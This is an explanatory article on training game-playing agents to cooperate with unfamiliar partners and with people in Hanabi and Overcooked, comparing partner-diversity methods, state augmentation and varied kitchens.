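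Some of H-Group's conventions follow from common sense, such as saving the last copy of a card. Others are more arbitrary, like which side of the road to drive on. Nothing in the rules of Hanabi makes the leftmost newly hinted card the one to play, so an agent that learns only from those rules cannot learn that its partner expects this.

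## Does training with many partners fix the problem?

An agent can't know in advance which conventions a new partner uses, but it can practise with partners that use different ones. This helps a good deal in Overcooked, where the best-known version, Fictitious Co-Play, scored much higher with people than self-play did, without using any human data. But putting more agents into one training run is not enough, because agents that learn together tend to settle on the same conventions.

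### Why agents that learn together end up alike

Suppose 32 agents learn in one population and often have to pass each other face to face. A pair scores a point when both agents pass on the same side, such as each on its own right. If 17 agents pass on the right and 15 on the left, an agent that passes on the left matches 14 of its 31 possible partners, and it would match 17 if it switched. Training therefore pushes it to switch, which makes the left even less rewarding for the agents that still use it. An even split doesn't last either, because each agent matches 15 partners and would match 16 if it switched.

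In a common-payoff game, training rewards agents for adopting the majority's convention. Population-based training (PBT) can speed up this convergence because it replaces low-scoring agents with copies of the best, and the agents it replaces may simply have a rarer convention. Competitive games can instead reward agents for differing from the majority, since paper wins more often when most of the population plays rock.

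While some agents pass on the left and others on the right, agents might learn to handle both. Once they all pass on the right, handling both no longer increases their reward, so training stops reinforcing it.

Larger populations may keep some variety. Carroll and colleagues' PBT agents came from populations of three, which Strouse and colleagues suspect is too few to stay varied. Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents together in random pairs, a method called population play, and these agents did significantly better than self-play agents. But they did much worse with people than an agent that practised with 32 separately trained partners.

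### Partners that no longer learn

In that second arrangement, the partners finish their own training first and form a frozen partner pool. If the pool contains the policies $B_1, \dots, B_n$, the new agent looks for

$$A^* = \arg\max_A \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} S(A, B_i)$$

When its partners are also learning, an agent can keep an awkward habit as long as they learn to work around it. Frozen partners don't learn, so the agent has to adjust to them.

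The passing problem shows what an AI can learn from training with many partners. Say the two players meet ten times in a game and score a point each time they get past each other. Half the partners in the pool always pass on the left, and the rest always pass on the right.

An agent that always passes on the right scores 10 with half of these partners and 0 with the rest, for an average of 5. An agent that guesses at the first meeting and then copies the side its partner used loses at most one point and averages 9.5. In self-play, both agents could score 10 with their own copies, so an agent has no reason to watch its partner. Training with the mixed pool gives it one, provided it can remember what its partner did earlier in the game.

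However, watching a partner helps only if the players meet more than once. In a single meeting, both agents would average half a point. For the same reason, training with a pool of self-play agents doesn't help in the lever game. The players choose only once, so the new agent would still match about one partner in nine.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues built their pool from 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seed. They saved three versions, or checkpoints, of each one: the untrained network, a version that earned about half the final reward, and the finished agent. This gave them 96 partners from 32 training runs. They then trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from the pool, which varied in conventions because of the seeds and in skill because of the checkpoints.

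Before testing with people, the researchers paired several versions of the agent with three kinds of partner: a human proxy, a varied set of self-play agents from other runs, and untrained agents. The table gives the average number of soups delivered in a 540-step game. Two of the versions had trained with partners that also differed in network size and in whether they had a memory.

| Partner in the test | Fictitious Co-Play | Without checkpoints | With varied networks | Varied networks, no checkpoints |
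| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without the checkpoints, the agent delivered fewer than half as many soups with the human proxy. Using varied networks recovered part of this loss but did not improve results when the checkpoints were included.

The researchers recruited 114 people online for the human test. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with agents from all the training methods in random order. Participants earned ten cents per dish, and the average bonus of $6.74 works out to a little over three dishes per game. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more dishes than teams with self-play, population-play or human-aware agents (p < .001 in each case), and they did at least as well as the other teams in every kitchen.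 Again, removing the checkpoints significantly lowered the score (p < .001).

In the recordings, the Fictitious Co-Play agent seemed to lack some of the habits Carroll and colleagues noticed in theirs. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. It also spent more time moving than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which may mean that people blocked its way less often. One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know they had to go around, while others got "stuck" until the participant moved.

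### Why weak partners matter so much

The range of skill among the partners mattered more than the number of training runs. An agent trained with checkpoints from four runs delivered 8.4 soups with the human proxy, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained with 32 finished partners. Using checkpoints from 32 runs raised the score to 10.6, but using 128 runs raised it only to 10.8.

A fully trained self-play agent reliably does its share of the work, so an agent that practises only with such partners can stand by the pot and wait for its partner to bring a plate. In the full pool, a third of the partners are untrained and act more or less at random. Waiting for one of them earns almost no reward, so the agent has to notice when its partner isn't helping and do the job itself. It also has to get around a partner that is in the way.

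People do not act randomly, but Strouse and colleagues found that they rarely moved, much like weak partners. An agent seldom sees this when it practises with experts. Without this experience, it copes badly with untrained partners, as the table shows (1.0 deliveries against 8.6).

Weak partners also leave things in odd places and stand where an expert never would. The checkpoints may help because the agent learns about less skilled partners or because it sees a wider range of kitchen situations. Removing the checkpoints removes both, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

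Training with many partners helps answer a question Carroll and colleagues left open, which is whether a practice partner has to resemble a person. None of the 96 partners imitated a person, yet the agent trained with them did better than one trained with a model that imitated human players, even when the test partner was another such model. The imitation model used in training had learned from half of just five recorded games per kitchen, so training with a better imitation might have produced a better agent.

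### Making the partners more varied

Partners trained from different random seeds may still learn the same convention. *PopGen* (2026) warns that if they do, the pool is hardly better than a single partner, and the new agent ends up as brittle as a self-play agent. *ConventionPlay* (2026), which uses other cooperative games, found that random starting points gave enough variety in those games, but notes that nothing guarantees clearly separate conventions.

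*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* gives an example of how a pool can fail. In a kitchen called Distant Tomato, the cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, but a mixture is worthless, and tomato soup takes more walking. Every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to make only onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent trained with this pool put onions in it.

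One way to get more variety is to pay for it. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, added a bonus for actions that the pool as a whole rarely takes. Their method, MEP, trains each partner with its own copy on the reward

$$R(s_t, a_t, b_t) - \alpha \ln \bar{B}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\bar{B}$ is the average of all the partners' action probabilities and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. If all five partners in a pool would take the same action, the bonus is zero. If only one of them would, it is about $1.6\alpha$.

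The bonus also rewards randomness. If five partners each stick to a different action, their average policy has an entropy of $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. In Counter Circuit, the two largest bonuses raised this entropy to 1.79, the maximum for six actions. Five partners can reach that maximum only by acting partly at random themselves. This isn't the same as having five different strategies, though it may still be useful, given how much weak partners help.

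MEP also makes the new agent practise more often with partners it scores poorly with, because an agent can otherwise raise its average score by improving with easy partners while neglecting difficult ones. In a test on Mechanical Turk, MEP had the highest average score with people, and its teams did about as well as two people playing together. Zhao and colleagues ran new games for MEP, Fictitious Co-Play and another method for varied partners, but reused the 2019 scores for self-play and PBT, so the comparison with those two also depends on the participants being similar.

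MEP's lead over Fictitious Co-Play almost disappeared when the tomato kitchen researchers tested both with people in a kitchen called Many Orders. MEP scored 321 and Fictitious Co-Play scored 317.

Counting unusual actions has another weakness. Two cooks may take different routes to the same pot and still divide the work in exactly the same way, so a partner used to one could work with the other at once. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* therefore measures variety by how badly the partners play together. Its method, CoMeDi, trains partners one at a time. Leaving out one further term, the $n$th partner maximizes

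$$S(B_n, B_n) - \alpha\, S(B_n, B^*)$$

where $B^*$ is the earlier partner it already plays best with. In the lever game with $\alpha = 1$, choosing a lever that an earlier partner uses earns $1 - 1 = 0$, and choosing a new one that also pays 1 earns 1.

This objective has an unwelcome solution. A partner can start each game with a secret sign, such as putting a plate in an odd place, and check whether the other player responds. The partner cooks normally if the other player responds and sabotages the game if not. Cross-play scores are then very low, even though the two players may otherwise cook in the same way.

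The missing term, called mixed-play, removes the incentive to sabotage. Some training games open with a random mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play, then continue as self-play without the players being told. A player can no longer conclude from a missing sign that the other player is a stranger, so it loses points if it sabotages the game. In a small game where two players balance on a beam, partners trained without mixed-play stepped off in 16% of cross-play games. Partners trained with it never did, though giving it too much weight made the new partner copy the first one's play exactly in 24% of games.

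The order in which partners are trained also affects stability. According to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025), an earlier method that trained all the partners at once to play badly together could be unstable, while CoMeDi makes training steadier by freezing each partner once it is finished.

The final CoMeDi agent trained by playing with itself and imitating all eight partners in its pool. With 25 people in Coordination Ring, it scored 3.68, compared with 2.48 for a version without mixed-play, 2.24 for an agent whose pool varied only in its actions, and 2.08 for self-play. An expert human partner scored 3.25 with the same people. The self-play agent scored lowest even though most of these people leaned towards its convention. The test didn't include Fictitious Co-Play, so it can't show whether choosing partners for low cross-play scores is better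 than taking them from different seeds and checkpoints.

All the partners so far try to earn the game's own points, apart from any bonus for being different. People may also have preferences of their own, such as disliking onions. Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), the method from the tomato kitchen study, gives each practice partner a private reward as well:

$$R_w = w_1 \phi_1 + w_2 \phi_2 + \dots + w_m \phi_m$$

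Each $\phi$ records an event, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the program draws the weights $w$ at random. The partner maximizes its private reward while its training companion maximizes the normal score. Different weights often produce the same behaviour, so the program keeps only partners whose event counts differ widely from one another. These partners make up half of the final pool of 36, and MEP partners make up the rest.

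Skipping this selection left a larger pool of 54 partners, but the agent trained with it did worse in two of the three kitchens tested. A pool can be varied on average and still contain near-duplicates, so *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* also compares pools by the difference between their two most similar partners.

In the Distant Tomato kitchen, the HSP agent scored 278 with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, while agents from the other pools scored between 16 and 23. The human test had 60 volunteers in five groups, one for each kitchen. In Many Orders, people scored 383 with HSP and between 317 and 324 with the others. HSP also did significantly better in Counter Circuit, but not clearly better in Asymmetric Advantages or Coordination Ring. In Distant Tomato, it was the only agent that added a tomato to a person's half-finished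 tomato soup, and it lost almost no points with people who used only onions.

Scores can miss differences in how agents cooperate, though. In Coordination Ring, HSP scored no better than the other agents, but the project page for *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes it as the only one that made way for people. The volunteers had also played freely with the agents before the scored games, so these results don't come from first meetings.

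A pool of separate partners also lacks the playing styles that fall between those of its members. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fills these gaps with a model that generates new partners. One network compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers, $z$, that describes a player's style. A second network predicts the player's next action from $z$ and the game so far. For each training game, the program draws a new $z$ at random, and the second network uses it to play as the partner. A $z$ between those of two known partners can produce a player with a mixture of their habits.

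The method, GAMMA, can learn from games played by an existing pool of agents or from recordings of people. Liang and colleagues found that it improved on the methods that supplied its simulated partners when the agents played with people. Later tests by other researchers are less favourable. In a 2026 study, people playing in a kitchen called Pipeline scored 174 with a GAMMA agent and 217 with a plain MEP agent, even though GAMMA had built its partners from MEP's.

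### Blocked squares, steering and separate skills

Three studies from May 2026 go beyond adding variety to a finished pool of partners. In the simplest, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, the program picks a situation from earlier games, such as a cook standing in a certain corner, and penalizes the practice partner for coming close to it. The partner then has to find another way to deliver the soup. The new agent isn't told what is blocked. It spends about half its practice with such partners and half with a copy of itself.

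A partner that avoids essential situations, such as picking up a plate, is useless. The program therefore estimates how much each block would hurt performance and gradually chooses the most harmful blocks less often. Unlike in Fictitious Co-Play, the partners keep learning alongside the agent. The changing penalties keep pushing them onto different routes, so agents that learn together need not become alike if something like these penalties keeps them different.

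The table shows average scores between agents from separate runs of each method:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | GAMMA | State blocking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 205 | 182 | 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 143 | 142 | 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 43 | 129 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 83 | 74 | 168 |

With 40 human participants, state blocking also had the highest score in all five standard kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery. Part of its lead may come from how the agents were trained. The researchers tuned their own method for each kitchen and trained both it and Fictitious Co-Play for 30 million steps, whereas Strouse and colleagues had trained their agents for a billion. The comparison is good evidence that state blocking learns quickly, but weaker evidence that it would beat a fully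 trained Fictitious Co-Play agent.

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that an agent also needs to learn which ways of working together are worth encouraging. They first train a varied pool of teams, with an extra reward for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. A second network then learns to recognise which of these teams a game in progress resembles. If it gives team $m$ the probability $p_m$, and $q_m$ is that team's usual score on a scale from 0 to 1, the current game is worth

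$$Q = \sum_m p_m q_m$$

The new agent earns a bonus whenever $Q$ rises over the next few steps. This rewards it for steering the team towards a pattern that has worked well before, even if the first soup is still many steps away.

Their human test had 30 participants. Ten played alone with the agents, and the other 20 played in pairs, with one agent joining each pair. In Pipeline, where ingredients go through a long chain of steps, single players scored 251 with the steering agent, against 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA. In Forced Coordination, pairs scored 479 with the steering agent, against 435 with MEP and 423 with GAMMA. The steering agent had no significant advantage in the other four combinations of kitchen and team size. The game also waited at every step until all players had acted, which removed the usual difference in speed between people and agents.

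A third approach changes the agent rather than the pool of training partners. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) splits the policy into two levels. The upper level follows the game and chooses one of five or six "skills", and the lower level turns that skill into moves. Without an extra reward, the skills tend to become the same. The researchers therefore reward the lower level for making each skill's action probabilities differ from the average over all skills, so that the upper level has several distinct options when a partner does something new.

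All the agents in this study trained with the same 16 partners and their earlier checkpoints, which makes it a cleaner test of the agent's design than most. Paired with a model trained to imitate human play, the two-level agent scored 149 in Cramped Room, while an agent in the style of Fictitious Co-Play scored 119. It also led in the other four kitchens, by as little as five points. The human test compared the agent only with an older two-level method. Of the 30 people who started, 24 completed both sessions. People scored more with the new agent in all five kitchens, including 118 against 80 in Cramped Room and 60 against 46 in Coordination Ring. It is not known whether they would also have scored more with it than with a Fictitious Co-Play agent.

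### Can a pool cover real people?

None of these methods comes with evidence that its pool covers the ways people play. Zhao and colleagues prove a minimum score for their agent when it plays with a person, but only if some member of the pool plays almost the same way as that person, and nobody can check this in advance for a new teammate.

Training with enough partners quickly gets harder as games become more complex. Ten independent choices between two conventions allow 1,024 combinations, and Strouse and colleagues concede that complex games might need unrealistically large pools. In one task from the state-blocking study, four agents start in the middle of a grid and must reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 987 with their own copies but only 236 with agents from other runs. Agents trained with state blocking scored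 957 with agents from other runs, so the number of conventions alone doesn't make the problem unsolvable.

The pool may not need to contain every possible partner, because an agent that has learned to watch which side its partner uses, and separately which pot, can handle a combination it has never seen. Fictitious Co-Play's results with human partners support this to some extent, because its pool contained no imitations of people. Its scores stopped rising at about 32 training runs. That could mean the pool was varied enough or, equally, that further runs kept producing the same kinds of partner, as they did in the tomato kitchen.

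HSP has a more formal answer, a proof that for any fixed way of playing, there is a private reward under which a partner could end up playing that way. This is a weaker result than it may seem, because a private reward of zero for every action meets the condition. The partner then has nothing to gain by changing its behaviour, whatever that behaviour is. In practice, HSP draws random weights for a list of events that the researchers chose, and a habit unrelated to those events may never appear. GAMMA has a similar limit. It can blend the habits in its data, but blending partners who cook onions is unlikely to produce one who insists on tomatoes.

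HSP's proof also leaves out people who adapt during the game. This is a serious omission because people do adapt, and an agent that has practised only with stubborn partners can learn a strategy that does badly with adaptive ones. If the partner in the ten meetings changes sides after every collision, an agent that always passes on the right averages 9.5 points, because they collide at most once. The agent that copies its partner's last move averages only 5, because if they collide at the first meeting, both change sides every time and keep colliding.

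An agent that keeps its side after a successful pass and picks a side at random after a collision averages about 9 points with either kind of partner. It would outscore both other agents in a pool with equal numbers of stubborn and adaptable partners. If all the partners were stubborn, the agent that copies would outscore it, so training with that pool would never favour it.

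## Is the trouble unfamiliar people or unfamiliar situations?

A partner who behaves differently also leaves the kitchen in a different state. So when a self-play agent fails with a stranger, it may be wrong about what the stranger will do next, or it may be in a position it never saw in training. In the second case it would probably fail with anybody, including a copy of itself. Training with a varied pool of partners addresses both problems, so its success can't show which matters more.

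### What each explanation predicts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) separated the two problems with small tests that put an agent in an awkward situation in an Overcooked kitchen. In some tests, the right move is the same whoever the partner is, such as delivering a finished soup that is standing on a counter. In others, the right move depends on the partner. For example, if the partner has stopped playing, the agent should take over its jobs, but the agent can only tell that the partner has stopped by watching for a while.

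None of the trained agents scored above 65% on the tests. A hand-designed planning program scored 86% on those about unfamiliar situations and at least 75% on those about unfamiliar partners, so the tests weren't unreasonably hard. Starting training games from a wider range of situations made the trained agents more robust on the tests but lowered their average reward in ordinary validation games.

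Such tests reveal weaknesses but not how much each weakness lowers the score in a normal game. To measure that, researchers can widen the range of situations an agent trains in without changing its partner. The agent still practises only with its own copy, but from many more starting points. This should help it play much better with strangers if unfamiliar situations are the trouble, but should help little if conventions are, because the copy follows the agent's own conventions from every starting point.

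The two problems are easy to confuse, as *OvercookedV2* shows with a variant of the game in which Bob has to guess whether Alice saw a cat or a dog. In the variant, Alice presses one of several buttons, numbered from 0. If she presses button $a$, bulb $2a$ lights up for a cat and bulb $2a + 1$ for a dog. Bob sees the bulb before he guesses. An even-numbered bulb always means a cat, whichever button Alice chose, so the players don't need to agree on anything.

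The researchers trained agents by self-play in ten separate runs, and agents from different runs failed to coordinate. If Alice always presses button 3 in training, Bob sees only bulbs 6 and 7. When another Alice lights bulb 10, he can answer correctly only by luck. A Bob who had trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random scored perfectly with the Alices from all ten runs. More experience of the bulbs was therefore enough to fix what looks like a clash of conventions.

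### Starting from other agents' situations

The researchers suspected that the original Overcooked kitchens work in much the same way. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents from Carroll and colleagues' experiment often got stuck. They stood in corners or kept putting down and picking up the same onion, although they could do every step needed to make another soup.

To test the idea, the researchers trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten with a method they call state augmentation:

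1. The program pairs every agent with every other and saves every tenth state from their games.
2. Each agent then trains with its own copy, starting every game from a saved state picked at random.
3. The program repeats both steps, ten times in all, without increasing the total amount of training.

Different agents never train together, so they can't settle on a convention by adapting to each other. But each agent practices continuing from situations the others created. The table shows an agent's average score when paired with a copy of itself and when paired with the other nine agents.

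| Kitchen | Self-play, own copy | Self-play, other agents | Augmented, own copy | Augmented, other agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents performed almost as well after changing partners. In the other three they performed much worse, and augmentation recovered much of the loss. *OvercookedV2* concludes that the original kitchens mostly test how many states an agent has covered in training and are unsuitable for comparing zero-shot coordination methods.

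The first half of that conclusion looks right for these agents, but it leaves a good deal unexplained. Across the three difficult kitchens, the total gap between self-play and cross-play scores fell from 283 points to about 122. Nearly all of the remaining gap is in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where the cooks circle a block and can meet head-on. Practising from a head-on meeting teaches two copies of an agent to get past each other, but agents from different training runs may still learn different ways of doing so. Some of the gap could also come from states that the method missed.

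The experiment also gave the augmented agents an advantage they wouldn't have with a human partner. The saved states came from games among the same ten agents that later served as test partners, so each agent had practised in the kinds of situation those partners create. The researchers expect generalization to be harder with partners who vary more in skill and strategy.

In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, the self-play agents in this study had no gap, but in the rerun of the 2019 experiment, a self-play agent scored only 68 with a cloned human. The two sets of agents came from different training code, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, agents from separate runs may play so much alike that cross-play hardly tests them, and a person can then expose a weakness that the other agents didn't.

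### When only one cook knows the recipe

In the original kitchens, both cooks can see everything and there is only one recipe. Overcooked V2 adds recipes and shows the current one on an indicator that a cook can read only from nearby. In the experiments, agents could see two squares in each direction and started in random places. The new test kitchens have two possible recipes, and the cooks lose 20 points for delivering the wrong dish, as many as they gain for the right one. Without this penalty, a cook could ignore its partner and alternate between the two dishes.

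There are three kinds of new kitchen, each in a simpler and a more complex version:

- In Grounded Coordination, one cook can read the recipe and the other has to prepare it. The first cook can press a button that reveals the recipe to the other, at a cost in points.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but the game signals when a delivery is correct. The cooks can use this to work out a code during the game.
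- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor a signal. The cook who knows the recipe has to show it by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

The first column of scores below is for self-play agents paired with copies of themselves. The other columns are for agents paired with agents from separate runs of the same method.

| Kitchen | Self-play, own copy | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
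| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |

A score of −81 means a pair delivered about four more wrong dishes than right ones. In recordings, self-play agents used private codes, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, they stalled or repeatedly delivered the wrong dish.

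*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) trained five self-play agents in the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen and found that pairs from different runs were either highly compatible or incompatible. One would expect this if each run settled on one of two opposite codes for the two recipes, because an agent that reads its partner's code backwards gets every dish wrong.

State augmentation raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112 in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, where players signal a recipe by starting to cook it. An onion in the pot is a step towards onion soup whoever put it there, so an agent that has seen enough half-filled pots can probably carry on. In the Grounded Coordination and Test-Time Protocol kitchens, all four scores stayed below zero. An agent that has seen an onion on every possible counter still doesn't know which recipe a stranger means by putting one there.

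The methods designed for unfamiliar partners didn't solve these kitchens either. Other-Play, which here swapped the labels of the two ingredients, mostly brought the negative scores closer to zero. Fictitious Co-Play was the only one of the four methods with a positive average in every kitchen, but its agents scored at most 95 even when paired with copies of themselves. Its pool came from only eight self-play runs, and a larger pool might have produced better agents. These results are for reinforcement learning. Chirra and colleagues report much higher cross-play scores for policies that language models wrote as code.

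### One agent in many kitchens

State augmentation gives an agent more experience of one kitchen. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, changed the kitchen itself. Write $S(A, B; m)$ for the score of policies $A$ and $B$ in kitchen $m$. Their method, cross-environment cooperation, looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[S(A, A; m)\big]$$

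The agent still trains by self-play, with no pool of partners and no bonus for unusual behaviour. The only difference is that each game takes place in a newly generated kitchen.

The researchers first tried the idea in a small game where two agents on a grid score by standing on different green squares. On a fixed grid, agents from one self-play run may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while agents from another learn the reverse. The researchers trained their agent with random starting places and random green squares, then tested it with agents from other runs on the fixed grid, which they had left out of its training. It scored 0.931, where an ideal partner would score 0.955. It also did better than an agent trained on that grid with Fictitious Co-Play. This is probably because on most random grids, one way of dividing the squares gives the agents shorter paths, so agents from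 separate runs learn the same sensible rule instead of an arbitrary one.

A second version added two pink squares, and the agents scored by standing on different squares of the same colour, so they also had to agree on a colour. The score of the agent trained on many grids fell to 0.404, still above Fictitious Co-Play (0.251) and ordinary self-play (0.083). Training on varied situations seems to help less when there are more equally good ways to coordinate.

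For Overcooked, their program takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, removes everything else, and places the onions, plates, pots and serving counters at random. It makes sure that soup can be made and sometimes rotates the layout by 90 degrees. The program can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens. The researchers kept the five originals out of training, but the agent had still practised in kitchens with the same walls, so the originals were only partly new to it.

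Agents trained in a single kitchen by Fictitious Co-Play scored zero in 100 newly generated ones. An agent trained in many kitchens averaged about 131 across the five original kitchens when paired with agents from other runs, more than any method that trained only in those five. In Counter Circuit, one ordinary self-play agent had learned to go clockwise and another anticlockwise, and they struggled when paired. An agent trained in many kitchens could work with either.

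Jha and colleagues also tested the agents with 80 people, 40 in Coordination Ring and 40 in Counter Circuit. Participants played short games with the different agents in random order. The agent trained in many kitchens scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play (p < .001), even though it had never trained in the test kitchen and Fictitious Co-Play had. Participants rated it well and collided with it less often than with the other agents.

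E3T scored highest. It is a self-play method that trains in a single kitchen, makes the practice partner act partly at random, and trains a network to predict the partner's actions. Jha and colleagues suggest that their own agent, which scored lower, may lose points because it tends to adapt to people even when their plans are poor.

Their project page gives the main lesson as "Environment diversity > Partner diversity". The human study supports only the narrower claim that varied kitchens helped an agent more than one particular pool of partners did. E3T's success doesn't show that partner diversity matters more either, because a partner that moves at random also creates unusual situations.

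Combining the two kinds of variety was difficult. When Jha and colleagues trained E3T across many kitchens, it scored 28 in cross-play in the five original kitchens, compared with 131 for training on varied kitchens alone. Learning was much slower, and they suspected that the combination needed a larger network and more training.

### Many kitchens and many partners

Zhang and colleagues made the combination work in 2026 by splitting the training into two stages. First, they trained partners separately by self-play across generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each. Six partners in three versions gave them a frozen pool of 18. Then they trained a new agent with partners from this pool, again across generated kitchens. The second stage maximizes

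$$\mathbb{E}_{m, B}\big[S(A, B; m)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\big]$$

The first term is the average score over kitchens $m$ and partners $B$. The second is a penalty for failing to predict what happens next. Here $z_t$ is the network's summary of the game so far, $a_t$ is the agent's own action, $p$ is the probability the network gave to the state that actually followed, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Since the next state depends partly on what the partner does, the network can't predict it well without learning something about the partner. Agents trained without the penalty had clearly lower cross-play scores.

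Their clearest evidence about the two explanations comes from a foraging game in which two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. The researchers varied where the goals were and held some arrangements back for testing. Agents trained by ordinary self-play or Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals were in new places. The self-play agent trained on many arrangements handled new places well but did worse with a new partner. When both the places and the partner were new, it scored about half as much as the agent trained with both many arrangements and varied partners.

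Training in varied situations doesn't always prevent conventions, because a convention can be a general rule. Suppose agents from one training run learn to meet at the upper goal, and agents from another learn to meet at the left-hand goal. Both rules work perfectly in self-play wherever the goals are, but when the goals are placed at random, the two rules lead to the same goal only about half the time.

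The same thing happened in Overcooked, where some of the partners trained across many kitchens preferred to set off clockwise from one corner of Coordination Ring and others anticlockwise. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the partners' choices differed in the same situations, on a scale where zero means they all act alike. The average over the five original kitchens was 0.299, barely below the 0.309 for partners that Fictitious Co-Play had trained in each kitchen separately. Training in many kitchens had left the agents with different habits, so if they still cooperate well across runs, it is probably because they can cope with those differences.

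In the human test, 73 participants each played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. They played one 200-step game with each of six agents: the new one, the self-play agent trained in many kitchens, and four agents trained only in that kitchen, either with varied partners or to identify their partners. The new agent scored significantly higher than all the others in both kitchens, although it had never trained in either. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

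The most relevant comparison is with the self-play agent trained in many kitchens. The new agent did better, but its advantage can't be attributed to varied partners alone, because it also had the prediction term. The test also left out E3T, which had outscored the same kind of self-play agent in the earlier study.

There is some evidence that the new agent had learned about its partners as well as its kitchens. The researchers could tell better than chance from the network's internal summary whether a partner was an early, middle or late version, and they became more accurate as the game went on. They couldn't do this with the self-play agent's network. The new agent also played differently with skilled and weak partners. In one Coordination Ring situation, one pot needs a single onion and a nearer pot needs two. With a skilled partner, the agent tended to use the nearer pot, apparently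 expecting the partner to finish the other. With a weak partner, it more often finished the farther pot itself.

### How much does each explain?

Unfamiliar situations probably account for more than half of the loss when self-play agents are paired with each other in the original kitchens. State augmentation closed 57% of the combined gap in the three difficult kitchens, and cross-play scores rose by even more because the agents also became better cooks. Conventions may explain much of the rest, especially where the cooks have to get around each other.

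It is harder to estimate how much of the trouble with people comes from narrow experience. The success of the agent trained in many kitchens suggests that a large part does, since that agent had only ever practised with its own copy. But wrong expectations also do damage. Carroll and colleagues' joint planner scored much worse with a cloned human, even though it could plan from any position. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* attributes its agent's results with people both to knowing several human-like conventions and to coping when people deviate from them.

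Agents with wider experience still could not solve most of the new kitchens. Conventions matter far more in games where players hold different information, such as Hanabi. A Hanabi agent could practise with every possible hand and still not know what an unfamiliar partner means by the hint "red".

A direct test for the original kitchens would pair people with two self-play agents that are identical except that one was trained with state augmentation. That agent would have started training games from states taken from other people's games. Any improvement would show how much unfamiliar situations had hurt performance. Neither *OvercookedV2* nor the two studies of varied kitchens made that comparison.

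## How much does learning from human play help?

An agent can learn what people mean by a hint such as "red" from records of their games. Carroll and colleagues' human-aware agent learned from about eight games per kitchen. For Hanabi and for Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, researchers have had more than 100,000 recorded games, enough to test how much human data can help. Agents that learned from these games played much better with people, or with models of people, than plain self-play agents did. Researchers have also tried to fix two weaknesses of practising with a cloned partner, but the results are less certain.

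### Weak clones and their quirks

A clone is often weaker than the players it copies. The strongest version of Maia, a chess program that imitates human moves, learned from players rated 1900 to 1999. According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), it plays clearly below that level except in very fast games, when people have little time to think. A clone picks its move in one step, without planning ahead as strong players do.

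Small errors also add up. Dizdarević and colleagues trained two clones on 101,096 two-player Hanabi games with an average score of 23.09. When paired with copies of themselves, the clones averaged only about 19.6 and 19.0. Most of the shortfall came from games in which they lost all three lives. This happened in 11% and 18% of their games, and in the rest they averaged about 22 and 23. A typical game lasts 66 turns, so a pair that blunders on just 1% of its turns will make at least one blunder in about half of its games. A blunder may also lead to a position that the training games don't cover, where the clone's next move is even less reliable.

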